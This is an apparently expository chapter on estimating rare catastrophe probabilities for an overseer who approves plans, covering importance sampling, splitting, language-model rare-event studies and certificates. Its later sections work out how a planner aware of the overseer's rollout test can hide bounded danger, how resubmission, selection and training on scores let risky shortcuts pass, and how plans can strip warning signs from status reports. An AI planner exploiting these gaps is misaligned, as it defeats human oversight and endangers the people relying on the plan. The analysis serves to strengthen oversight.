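If 60 of the 100 runs tie for the lowest score, the overseer should discard all 60 and multiply by 0.4. Discarding only 25 of them and multiplying by 0.75 would be wrong, because the other 35 got no further than those 25.

The estimate is unbiased when the levels are fixed, as *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) explains. This is less obvious when the runs determine the levels. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proved it for an idealized form of the method. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) extended the proof to simulations that move in discrete steps, for any score and any number of runs, provided the algorithm handles ties correctly.

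A bad score can still make a single estimate far off. Suppose a flood causes one in a hundred backup failures and also guarantees that the other three safeguards fail. The true probability of catastrophe is then about 0.0011. A score that counts failed safeguards gives flooded and dry runs the same value after the first stage, and 78% of batches have no flooded run among the survivors. Those batches give an estimate near 0.0001, eleven times too low. The other 22% give estimates several times too high, so the average is still correct.

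Researchers call this "apparent bias". Bréhier and colleagues found that, when they repeated the algorithm too few times, two scores could give estimates whose confidence intervals did not overlap, even though both methods were unbiased. The ideal score for a state is the probability of catastrophe from that state. This score would separate the flooded runs from the dry ones immediately but, like the ideal proposal, it requires knowing the answer in advance.

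### Catastrophe without warning

Splitting depends on intermediate states between safety and catastrophe. Suppose a single event, such as a fault in the storage controller, destroys all the hospital's records with probability 0.0001, and every run looks the same until it happens. The catastrophe is then the only level, so there is one stage with probability 0.0001, and splitting is the same as plain sampling.

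The result can be worse if the plan has both a gradual route to catastrophe and a sudden one. The rival plan, for example, has a 1 in 10,000 chance that a power failure disables all nine safeguards before any of them is needed. Only the 111 runs of the first stage start early enough to include the power failure, so 99% of batches will miss it. The remaining stages then proceed normally, and the overseer gets what looks like a measurement of around 1 in a billion when the true probability is 1 in 10,000. A thousand plain rollouts with no catastrophe would at least have given the overseer an upper bound of 0.003.

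An overseer who knows about the power failure can use importance sampling, since raising the probability of one known event is easy. Some other events seem sudden only because the score omits their warning signs. For example, a storage controller may run hot for hours before it fails. If the simulator models the controller's temperature, the overseer can add temperature to the score and recover the intermediate levels.

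The planner can also remove the warning. Suppose the overseer scores each run from a status report written into the plan, and the report shows only whether the records are intact. The records are still intact after one, two or three safeguards have failed, so every run short of catastrophe gets the same score. The overseer is then back to plain sampling, even though the simulator contains all the levels it needs. A plan that tests all four safeguards in one indivisible step has the same effect, because there is no point between failures at which to save a run. Neither requires intent to deceive, since a report that all records are intact is a natural thing for a plan to produce. The overseer can avoid the first problem by calculating the score from the simulator's own state. Somebody has to break the step into smaller ones to avoid the second.

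### Splitting inside a language model

Restarting a run works because the chance events after the restart can turn out differently. A language model that always picks its most likely next token has no such events, so the only randomness is in its input. Splitting can still work if we make a small random change to each copy of the input and keep only the changes that leave its score above the current level. But text is awkward to change slightly, because there is nothing halfway between two words.

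In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) therefore change the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally, just before it picks the next token. Their task, taken from Wu and Hilton (2024), is to estimate how often a small model picks a particular unlikely token when given random inputs from a specified distribution. The score is the model's rating of that token minus its rating of the best alternative. The method keeps a population of 2,000 activations and retains the top 40% at each level. A token with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels.

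Wu and Hilton had tried two approaches. The first was two versions of importance sampling over inputs, which searches for text that produces the target token. The second, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), also uses activations. It splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. This produces about 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,536 real ones, but the calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, which they may not be.

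The comparison covered one-, two- and four-layer models, eight kinds of input, and tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token, so it estimated exactly zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, though its errors varied more from token to token and some of its estimates were far too low.

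Which method is best depends on the penalty for each kind of error. For a true probability q and an estimate p, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

The penalty is 5.9 for an estimate a thousand times too high, 992 for one a thousand times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite penalties by using the true probabilities to adjust the estimates before scoring them, but an overseer would not have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu instead changed the penalty so that it is large but finite for an estimate of zero, and added a setting for how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At one value of that setting, the penalty is about 59 for an estimate a thousand times too high or too low. The table gives the average penalty, so lower is better. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

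| Penalty | Layers | Better of two importance samplers | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal | 1 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| Roughly equal | 2 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| Roughly equal | 4 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| Heavier for underestimates | 1 | 84,000 | 8 | 670 |
| Heavier for underestimates | 2 | 285,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| Heavier for underestimates | 4 | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

The hospital's overseer has reason to prefer the heavier penalty, because wrongly approving the records plan loses 90 units on average, while wrongly rejecting the rival forgoes 8. QLD tends to overestimate, but its estimates are not safe upper bounds. Under the heavier penalty, an overestimate can never incur a large penalty because a probability cannot exceed 1, so an average penalty of 2,000 is possible only if QLD badly underestimated some tokens.

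Repeating the splitting estimate did little to reveal its errors. Parulekar and Liu ran it five times on each of 264 cases and found that differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variation in error. An estimate that was a thousand times too low would usually be about as low on the next run.

Parulekar and Liu trace many of the worst underestimates to their assumption about how a model's activations are distributed. Nobody has a formula for that distribution, so they fitted one. The hospital's overseer doesn't need this assumption, because the hospital's simulator supplies its own chance outcomes. For the 12 tokens they tested on the hardest kind of input, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low with an ordinary bell curve, 8% with the heavier-tailed curve they adopted, and none with one heavier still. The method may also reach activations that correspond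 to no actual text.

Splitting's advantage over QLD under the roughly equal penalty is modest. It weakened when Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the least reliable reference values, especially for the two-layer model. If a token has a probability of one in a billion, Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion random inputs produce it only about four times, so its reference value has a relative error of 48%. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD. These results cover only single tokens from very small models, and Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether they hold at modern scale.

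### RARETRAP and its constructed prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RARETRAP, a method that applies splitting to whole answers and needs no access to the model's internals. The method first constructs a distribution of prompts. It draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points in the embedding space of a second model, the surrogate, where each token is represented by a point. It then replaces each of the 40 points with the nearest token to produce a prompt. A small change to the 200 numbers usually changes only some of the tokens, which solves the problem of how to make small changes to text.

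The severe behaviours they measure are wasteful, not violent or deceptive. One is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, and the other is extreme repetition, scored by how few of an answer's two-, three- and four-token sequences are distinct. They use subset simulation, which *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats as another name for adaptive multilevel splitting. The method starts with 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 with the most severe answers, and alters those to make 900 new prompts. It repeats this until at least a tenth of the answers reach the target.

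For example, when Qwen3-14B was its own surrogate, the longest tenth of its first 1,000 answers had at least 440 tokens. The next level was 645 tokens, and about 331 of the 1,000 prompts above that level led to answers of 20,000 tokens or more. The estimated probability of such an answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or 0.0033. Answers of a few hundred tokens therefore helped predict answers thirty times as long.

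The researchers tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, along with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows some of the results for answers of at least 20,000 tokens.

| Model | Surrogate | Estimated probability | Answers evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.0 | 200 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | itself | 0.545 | 200 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0093 | 2,800 |
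| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.013 | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high reasoning setting) | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.00034 | 3,700 |

RARETRAP can compute these probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations, as Eshra and colleagues state in their summary, but only when the behaviour is common. The procedure first tries 200 prompts, and if at least 20 of them produce the behaviour, it reports that fraction and stops. This is plain sampling without splitting, and it happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models. The rarer cases took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations. Splitting helped in these cases, since 3,700 plain prompts would have produced only about one very long answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

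In four cases the researchers compared the estimates with plain sampling, and the averages over five runs agreed with it. They do not claim accuracy for much smaller probabilities, and they acknowledge that RARETRAP does not correct for ties. In one test with Qwen3-14B, using 100 random numbers per prompt instead of 200, the first two levels were both 275 tokens. The second stage made no progress, so counting it as another factor of 0.1 would have made the estimate ten times too low. They report no probability for that test.

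Each figure is the probability that a prompt from this constructed distribution leads to the behaviour. The open-weight models always picked their most likely next token, so for them the prompt is the only source of randomness. For the two commercial models, the figure also includes randomness in the answers and the effect of the provider's filter, which blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eshra and colleagues say these are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. Nobody chose the prompts for their meaning, and changing the surrogate can change the figure by a large factor, nearly 60 for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2.

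A shared distribution like this is useful for comparing models. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate for all ten open-weight models, the probability of a very long answer ranged from 0.0013 to 1. But an overseer couldn't multiply one of these probabilities by the harm from a failure to get the expected harm. If the hospital's plan used a model to answer staff questions, the overseer would need the probability of failure over the questions that staff actually ask.

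## How a low estimate can be wrong

Importance sampling and splitting can both produce an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. This happens when a plan has more than one route to catastrophe and the method steers nearly all the rollouts towards one of them.

Suppose the hospital can also lose its records while every safeguard is working. A brief network outage, unconnected with the safeguards, has a probability of 0.001 during the move. If all four safeguards are working, they respond to the outage at the same time and overwrite one another's copies. If any of them has failed, the conflict does not arise. The probability of this outage route is

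0.9⁴ × 0.001 ≈ 0.00066,

which raises the total probability of catastrophe from 0.0001 to about 0.00076.

The overseer does not know about the conflict. As before, it raises each safeguard's failure probability to 0.5 and changes nothing else. All four safeguards now work in only one rollout in sixteen, instead of about two in three, so the outage route is ten times rarer in the rollouts than in reality. It does not appear at all in 94% of batches of 1,000 rollouts. In such a batch, the overseer sees about 62 catastrophes, all from failed safeguards, and estimates the probability of catastrophe as 0.0001, with a relative error of 12%. The true value is six times the upper end of the 95% interval. Plain sampling with the same number of rollouts would have shown at least one catastrophe 53% of the time.

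The mistake doesn't change the verdict on the records plan, which was already unacceptable at 0.0001, but it would change the verdict on the rival plan. All nine of the rival's safeguards work at the same time 39% of the time, so the same conflict would cause an average loss of about 387 units, against a benefit of 8. An overseer who raised each failure probability to 0.9 would almost certainly miss the conflict and approve the plan based on an estimate of one in a billion, with a relative error of 4%.

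### Why the error bar stays narrow

The overseer calculates the error bar from the spread of the same rollouts that gave the estimate. A rollout that reached the outage route would have a weight of 0.6561/0.0625, or about 10.5, while each of the 62 catastrophes has a weight of 0.0016. Nearly all of the estimate's true variance comes from these rare, heavily weighted rollouts. With them included, the relative error is about 350%, three times that of plain sampling. But most batches contain none of them, so the calculated error leaves out most of the variance and is too small. When a batch does contain one, the estimate jumps to about 0.011, fourteen times too high.

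Plain sampling has the same flaw, but there it is easier to notice. A thousand rollouts without a catastrophe give an estimate of zero with an error bar of zero, which few people would trust. The flaw is harder to notice when the sample contains sixty-two catastrophes, because that looks like plenty of data.

A standard way to choose a proposal distribution is to use large deviations theory, which identifies the most likely way for a rare event to happen. Glasserman and Wang (1997) acknowledged in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* that this can reduce variance by many orders of magnitude, but gave examples where it provably performs badly. In some, the variance falls more slowly than under plain sampling.

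*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proved that the poor performance can also go unnoticed. In the simplest case, a system fails if a number drawn from a standard bell curve is either very high or very low, and the tester moves the centre of the curve to the high threshold. If the thresholds are 4 and −3, low failures are over forty times as common as high ones, but the moved curve produces a low failure only about once in a trillion draws. The tester will almost certainly report only the probability of a high failure, with a modest estimated error.

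They also tested a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve gave about half the true probability, although its reported relative error was below 5% in most settings. It did well when allowed two bell curves. Adaptive multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. An error of a factor of two would seldom matter for probabilities as small as theirs (one was 4 in 10²⁴), but the factor grows with the share of the risk that lies in the missed region, and in the hospital example it is 7.6.

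Splitting would miss the outage route no matter how many runs the overseer added, because its first stage discards every run in which the backup works.

The overseer also can't safely keep sampling until the error bar is small enough. In *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015), Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any chosen tolerance, the error bar will very probably fall within it by some sample size that depends only on the tolerance, not on the problem. The sample size in their proof is astronomically large, so it does not predict when this stopping rule will go wrong in practice. They conclude that the rule is fundamentally flawed because the error bar is itself estimated by importance sampling, so it fails when the main estimate does.

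*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) recounts the result that roughly e^D rollouts are enough, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual distribution of catastrophes and the proposal. For the hospital's failed safeguards alone, e^D is 16. Including the outage route raises it to about 4,300, and even that is too low, because the altered probabilities produce the route only once in 16,000 rollouts. An overseer who doesn't know about the route would calculate 16 and believe that 1,000 rollouts were more than enough.

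### Effective sample size

The usual health check for importance sampling is the effective sample size. It estimates how many equally weighted rollouts would be as informative as the weighted ones. If w̄ᵢ is a rollout's weight divided by the total of all the weights, the formula is

ESS = 1 / Σ w̄ᵢ².

The effective sample size ranges from 1, when a single rollout has all the weight, to N, when all N rollouts have equal weight. A low value is a useful warning that the estimate depends on only a few rollouts. It would be close to 1 for the overseer who altered 40 irrelevant chance nodes.

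For the overseer who missed the outage route, the effective sample size is about 138 out of 1,000. It would be the same if the conflict did not exist, because the formula uses only the weights, and these don't depend on which rollouts end in catastrophe. Restricting the formula to the 62 catastrophes is worse, because their weights are identical and the result is a perfect 62 out of 62.

*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) shows that a sampler, a program that draws examples from a target distribution, can have a high effective sample size while missing most of the target. One sampler reproduced only one of eight clusters and missed 87% of the target, yet its effective sample size was about 99% of the maximum. Xu proves that if a sampler matches part of the target exactly, its effective sample size is at the maximum however much it leaves out. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*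 (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) also argues that the measure's derivation involves so many assumptions that it is hard to defend even as an approximation.

### Using more than one proposal

An overseer can build several proposals independently and compare their estimates. If the estimates differ by more than their error bars allow, at least one proposal has missed something. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the proposals may all miss the same thing. For example, raising the failure probabilities to 0.5 in one batch and 0.7 in another gives an estimate of 0.0001 both times. The comparison is informative only if the proposals differ in what they treat as dangerous, for instance if one tracks the number of failed safeguards and another the number of records without a good copy.

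*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) offers a partial check on this by measuring how many effectively different proposals a set contains. This measure can detect proposals that duplicate one another when the effective sample size does not. But even very different proposals can all miss the same route.

Gentler proposals are less likely to miss a route altogether. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a problem with three failure regions. Proposals concentrated on the regions already found missed the third and gave clearly biased estimates, while proposals that put more probability on extreme values were more likely to find it. For the hospital, raising the failure probabilities to 0.3 instead of 0.5 would increase the chance of seeing the outage route from 6% to 21%, but it would also increase the error for the failed-safeguard route from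 12% to 35%.

Once the overseer knows about both routes, it should give each its own proposal. A single set of altered probabilities can't serve both, because one route needs the safeguards to fail and the other needs them to work. In *Semantic Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking*, Hansen, Wrage and colleagues similarly call the usual practice of shifting an input's distribution ineffective when the dangerous inputs form separate regions. The overseer can draw half the rollouts with the safeguards' failure probabilities set to 0.5, and the other half with the outage's probability set to 0.5 and the safeguards' failure probabilities unaltered. It then weights each rollout by its actual probability divided by the average of its probabilities under the two proposals.

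### Keeping some plain rollouts

The overseer can guard against routes it does not know about by drawing some of the rollouts with their actual probabilities, which is called a defensive mixture. If half the rollouts are plain, the mixture gives every path at least half its actual probability, so no weight can exceed 2. The relative error is then at most about 1.4 times that of plain sampling, however badly the overseer chose the other half.

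| How the overseer uses 1,000 rollouts | Chance of seeing the outage route | Actual relative error |
|---|---|---|
| All with safeguard failures raised to 0.5 | 6% | 350% |
| Half of those, half plain | 30% | 145% |
| All plain | 48% | 115% |
| Half aimed at each route | almost 100% | 6% |

The mixture helps, but 70% of batches still miss the outage route and give an estimate near 0.0001. Using the mixture only raises the calculated error for the failed-safeguard route from 12% to 18%.

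A separate plain run serves much the same purpose and is easier to interpret. If the estimate of 0.0001 were right, 1,000 plain rollouts would include a catastrophe about 9.5% of the time, so a single catastrophe is only mild statistical evidence against it. But the overseer can look at how that rollout went wrong. If all four safeguards were working, the rollout followed a route that never appeared in the other batch, and the overseer can aim a new proposal at that route. If the plain run has no catastrophes, the overseer still has the rule-of-three bound of 0.003, which doesn't depend on any proposal. For a 95% chance of seeing the outage route, the plain run would need about 4,600 rollouts.

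The overseer can also search for catastrophes without using the proposal, then check whether the proposal ever draws them. Xu's remedy for incomplete samplers starts many searches from scattered points, estimates how much probability surrounds each peak they find, and compares that with where the sampler's draws fall. In the main tests, this took 2.7% as much computation as training the sampler. A second test checks whether a larger search finds anything new. It cleared 16 of 60 configurations, and 15 of those were accurate to within 0.01. In the other, both the small and the large search had found the same four of eight peaks. Both the search and this second test can therefore miss a route to catastrophe that is hard to reach.

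### What a guarantee requires

A certificate against underestimation is an upper bound that holds with a stated confidence even if the proposal is poor. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one from the defensive mixture, to check sets of starting conditions that a simplified model had classed as safe. If W is the largest possible weight and V is the variance of the weighted results in the sample, then with confidence 1 − β the failure probability is at most

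p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)).

The last term accounts for heavy rollouts that the sample may have missed. With 1,000 rollouts, half of them plain, and 95% confidence, that term alone is 0.017. The bound is valid, since the true probability is 0.00076, but it allows an expected loss of 17,000 units. It is also nearly six times the 0.003 bound that 1,000 clean plain rollouts would give.

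A better formula could tighten this bound only so far. If the altered half almost never draws some route, the only evidence against that route is the 500 plain rollouts, which can't lower the bound below about 0.006. The number of plain rollouts therefore limits any certificate that assumes nothing about where the catastrophes are.

Dietrich and colleagues used far more runs to test a simulated drone with a failure probability of 0.0137. With a million runs, 85% of which followed the actual distribution, they obtained a bound of 0.0138, slightly better than the standard bound of 0.0143 from a million plain runs. Failures in that test were over a hundred times as common as the loss of records through failed safeguards.

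Xu gives a general reason to expect such limits. For any method that examines a finite number of points, one can construct two targets that look the same at all those points, even though the sampler covers nearly all of one and almost none of the other. Getting a much tighter guarantee than plain sampling provides requires knowing more about which outcomes are catastrophic.

It helps to know that making conditions worse never makes the outcome better, a property Arief and colleagues call orthogonal monotonicity. If a run was safe, every milder run must be safe too. Their method treats only those milder runs as safe, counts almost everything else as a possible failure, and estimates the probability of that larger set. The result is an upper bound, up to sampling error, provided the random inputs follow a known bell curve and the method finds every locally most likely failure in the larger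 set. In the tests where they could calculate the true value, the bounds always contained it.

The hospital's plan violates the assumption. An outage with one failed safeguard is harmless, but an outage with no failed safeguards is a catastrophe. An overseer who had seen the harmless case would conclude that the milder outage must also be safe, and would certify a bound that leaves out most of the risk.

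The overseer may instead have a formula for the dangerous region. Crespo and Montomoli consider regions defined by polynomial inequalities, where an optimisation method can provably find all the likeliest failure points within a chosen area. Few plans come with such a formula, but some are written as readable code.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines proof and sampling for programs whose inputs have a known distribution. Its tool, DiSE, divides the inputs into regions according to the program's branches. A solver tries to prove that every input in a region leads to the same outcome, and DiSE samples only the regions where the solver can't prove this. Any region that neither method has resolved adds its whole probability to the uncertainty, so unexamined regions widen the interval.

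Suppose the solver could prove that, without an outage, the hospital loses its records only if all four safeguards fail. The unresolved region would then be the outage, which has a probability of 0.001. Before drawing any rollouts, the overseer would know that the probability of catastrophe is at most about 0.0011. In rollouts confined to the outage, the hospital would lose its records 66% of the time, so the overseer would almost certainly notice the conflict. Ray and Thakkar report that, on suitable programs, the tool needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling to certify the same interval. The current version handles only deterministic programs with independent whole-number inputs, though it can treat a random seed as an input. For a plan written in ordinary language, the proof would apply only to a translation of the plan into code.

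### A method checked against known answers

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, apply importance sampling to language models that almost never fail. Their work shows how hard it is to check an error bar without a certificate. They turned school mathematics problems into templates with about 100,000 versions each by varying the names and numbers. They then used the cross-entropy method to learn which versions a model tended to get wrong, while keeping a weight of between 10% and 50% on plain sampling. The largest saving over plain sampling alone was 156-fold, though most were below tenfold.

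Their 99% intervals use a normal approximation, which has the weakness described above. To test the intervals, they ran each model on every version of a problem, stored between 16 and 40 answers to each, and calculated a reference failure rate from those answers. They then reported the settings in which the intervals contained the reference rate between 98% and 100% of the time. This is a sound way to show what the method can achieve when it works. The hospital's overseer could not choose its settings this way, because it would already need to know the failure rate.

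### Errors in the simulator

Like the rule-of-three bound, all these estimates and certificates apply only inside the simulator. If its designers left out the network, the outage route has probability zero there, and no proposal, mixture or certificate can account for it. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026) states that importance sampling is unbiased for the probability under the nominal model, the one the analyst assumed. DNV, an assurance company that took part in Dietrich and colleagues' work, attaches the same condition to the certificate in its account of their method, *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*.

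Dietrich and colleagues' driving example shows how much can depend on one assumption. They took starting positions from which a car could avoid hitting the one in front if it braked at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated the same positions with braking of 3, a typical figure for motorway driving. About 0.8% of the supposedly safe positions led to a collision. They chose the difference in braking deliberately, but no amount of sampling from the first model would have revealed it.

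Simulator error matters most when the estimate is tiny. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated risk is the risk given that the calculation is sound. If the chance of a flaw in the theory, the model or the arithmetic is much larger than the calculated risk, the figure is suspect. The rival plan's estimated risk is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator lacks an important route, and the probability of catastrophe in that case is 1 in 100, that possibility alone contributes a risk of 0.00001, ten thousand times the estimate. The expected loss from it is 10 units, against a benefit of 8.

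Both of those numbers are guesses, and an overseer who guessed pessimistically enough could reject any plan. The same doubt applies to leaving the records on the old system. Still, the argument helps in deciding where to focus effort. Reducing the sampling error on an estimate of one in a billion from 70% to 4% achieves little if the doubt about the simulator is thousands of times larger.

An overseer can ask the simulator's designers to list what it runs, what it replaces with a fixed response, and when it stops. The overseer can also ask them to test it against past incidents. If they can reproduce only 24 of 30 known cases in which hospitals lost data during a move, the other six happened in ways the simulator can't represent. Two teams could build simulators separately and run the same forced branches in both. Where the results differ, at least one simulator is wrong.

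A simulator's accuracy on ordinary days is weak evidence that the estimate is right, because the estimate depends on unusual days. Suppose the designers fitted the simulator to logs of 1,000 real moves. If each safeguard fails one time in ten, only about four of those moves would include three or more failures. Importance sampling simulates many such moves, even though the simulator has the least data on them. The overseer should therefore ask for tests of these cases, such as switching off three safeguards on a copy of the real system and comparing the results with the simulator's predictions.

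### When a language model does the simulating

A language model can simulate things that are hard to program, such as staff who misread an instruction. It can also stand in for a real database by generating its responses. The model's mistakes then become errors in the simulation, and they may not average out over many rollouts.

Kim and colleagues found that the failures of the three small models they tested were far from random. In one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Taking a majority vote over several answers removed the occasional slips and left the consistent errors more prominent. The study covered arithmetic, but a model that simulates a hospital could plausibly err in the same way. If it wrongly assumes that restoring a very large archive always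 succeeds, every rollout that relies on the restore will end well, and a vote among ten simulated restores won't reveal the error because all ten will succeed.

The overseer can reduce this risk by using the model for as little of the simulation as possible. Real database software can carry out the restore on a test copy, while the model simulates only the people. For the steps the model simulates, the overseer can compare a sample of its responses from the rare branches with what the real system does. Kim and colleagues' method could help choose that sample by learning which inputs make the model go wrong on steps whose correct outcome is known. The overseer can also compare the responses with those of a different model, although models trained on similar text may make the same error.

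Probabilities need separate evidence. If the model decides whether the technician answers the phone, how often it writes "no answer" depends on its training and the prompt's wording, and may not match the hospital's call records. It is safer to draw that outcome outside the model, using a probability from the records, and then tell the model the result. The overseer can then also change the probability and calculate the importance weight exactly.

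## A planner that knows it will be sampled

In the examples so far, nobody arranged a plan's risks with the overseer's test in mind. Suppose the planner knows that the overseer will approve any plan that gets through 1,000 plain rollouts without a catastrophe. The planner can make a catastrophe rare enough for the plan to pass, but making it rarer also lowers its expected harm, which limits how much danger can get past the overseer.

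### The most that can pass unseen

A plan that ends in catastrophe with probability p passes N rollouts with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that it passes the test and then ends in catastrophe when the hospital carries it out is

p(1 − p)^N.

The derivative of this with respect to p is

(1 − p)^(N−1) × [1 − (N + 1)p],

which is zero at p = 1/(N + 1). At that point the product is just under 1/(eN), where e is about 2.718. For 1,000 rollouts it is 0.000368, so with a loss of 1,000,000 units, the expected loss that passes unseen is at most about 368 units.

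| Probability of catastrophe | Chance of passing 1,000 rollouts | Expected loss if the plan runs | Expected loss that passes unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99% | 10 | 9.9 |
| 0.0001 (the records plan) | 90% | 100 | 90 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 1,000 | 368 |
| 0.003 | 5% | 3,000 | 149 |
| 0.01 | 0.004% | 10,000 | 0.4 |

A planner can therefore hide a limited amount of danger. The limit falls only in inverse proportion to the number of rollouts, so ten times as many would reduce it from 368 units to 37. Reducing it to 10 units, the benefit of the records plan, would take about 37,000 rollouts.

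The same bound appears in software engineering. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived it for programs in continuous use, and Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, derived it for separate tests. For a program with several faults, the worst case requires all of them to have the same failure rate. The failure rates of accidental faults usually vary, and Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if they were spread over five orders of magnitude, the bound could be about four times too pessimistic. A planner that chose its risks to suit the test would have no reason to vary their probabilities, so the overseer can't count on the bound being too pessimistic.

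The 368 is an average that includes cases where the overseer rejects the plan. A plan with p = 0.001 that has already passed still has an expected loss of 1,000 units. The bound is useful for judging the overseer's procedure, but the rule of three is more informative about a particular plan.

The bound also assumes that the planner gets only one attempt. Suppose it can submit 20 slightly different plans, each with p = 0.0025, until one passes. Each plan has an 8% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 82%, and the expected loss that gets through is about 2,050 units.

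Repairing plans can have a similar effect. In Bishop's model, programmers fix each fault when it first causes a failure, and the bound for n faults is n/(eN). If the overseer removed each catastrophe it found and approved the rest of the plan, ten routes to catastrophe could together get an expected loss of nearly 3,700 units past the overseer. Rejecting the whole plan at the first catastrophe keeps the limit at 368 units, however many routes there are.

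### Picking the best of fifty honest plans

A dangerous plan can also get past the overseer without anyone intending it. Suppose the hospital receives fifty honest plans for moving its records. Forty-five of them each use nine safeguards and bring 8 units of benefit, like the rival plan. The other five take the same shortcut, each using only four safeguards and bringing 10 units. The overseer has a larger budget than usual, so it runs 1,000 rollouts of each plan and picks the one with the highest average.

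Each shortcut plan has a 90% chance of showing no catastrophe and scoring 10. The overseer picks a safe plan only if all five shortcut plans show a catastrophe, about one time in 130,000. Choosing at random would pick a risky plan only one time in ten.

Using the same random draws for every plan would help a little. The five shortcut plans would then fail together, and the overseer would pick a safe plan 9.5% of the time.

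Training a planner on the overseer's scores repeats this selection many times. With enough rollouts, training would include some catastrophes, but they would discourage the shortcut only if each counted for its full loss. If the training method capped losses at 1,000 units to keep learning stable, the shortcut's average loss would be 0.1 units, less than its gain of 2.

Investors have the same problem when they choose among many funds. Foster, Stine and Young (2011), in *A Markov Test for Alpha*, point out that if 100 funds that don't beat the market each take a test at the 5% level, about five will pass by luck. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of candidates. By their test, results as good as Berkshire Hathaway's had at most about a 0.1% chance of arising by luck. If Berkshire is treated as the best of 500 stocks, the correction raises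 that figure to 47.5%, which is unremarkable.

For the best of fifty plans, the correction raises the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 clean rollouts from 0.003 to about 0.007. The corrected bound is more realistic, but it doesn't help the overseer choose, because it is the same for every plan with a clean record. To tell the plans apart, the overseer needs to know where the extra 2 units come from.

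### Foster and Young's fund managers

The closest worked example concerns hedge funds, which often report their gains and losses without disclosing how they invest. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) imagine a manager called Oz who has $100 million of investors' money and no investment skill. He promises to beat one-year government bonds, which pay 4%. His fee is 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above 4%.

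Oz sells about 111 options, each of which pays the buyer $1 million if the stock market rises by more than a stated amount during the year. The chance of this is 10%, so each option sells for $100,000. He puts the original $100 million and the $11.1 million from the sales into government bonds, which is enough to pay every buyer.

Nine times in ten, the options expire worthless and the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. Otherwise Oz pays out $111 million, and his investors are left with about $4.5 million. On average, the fund earns about what the bonds alone would have. But over five years, it has a 59% chance of never crashing, and Oz's expected fees exceed $19 million.

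The example generalises to a theorem. Suppose a manager wants to multiply a fund of size w by x, relative to a benchmark such as government bonds. The manager sells xw options, each of which pays 1 unit with probability 1 − 1/x. The sales bring in

xw × (1 − 1/x) = xw − w,

so the fund now holds xw, exactly enough to cover the options. With probability 1/x they expire and the manager keeps everything. Otherwise the fund is wiped out. The average result is w, so the manager has added nothing.

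Repeating this every year produces any chosen series of excess returns x₁, x₂, …, x_T with probability

1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T).

An unskilled manager can therefore have a 74% chance of matching the ten-year record of a skilled manager who beats the benchmark by 3% every year, or a 39% chance if the skilled manager beats it by 10% a year. The unskilled manager doesn't need to know how the skilled one invests.

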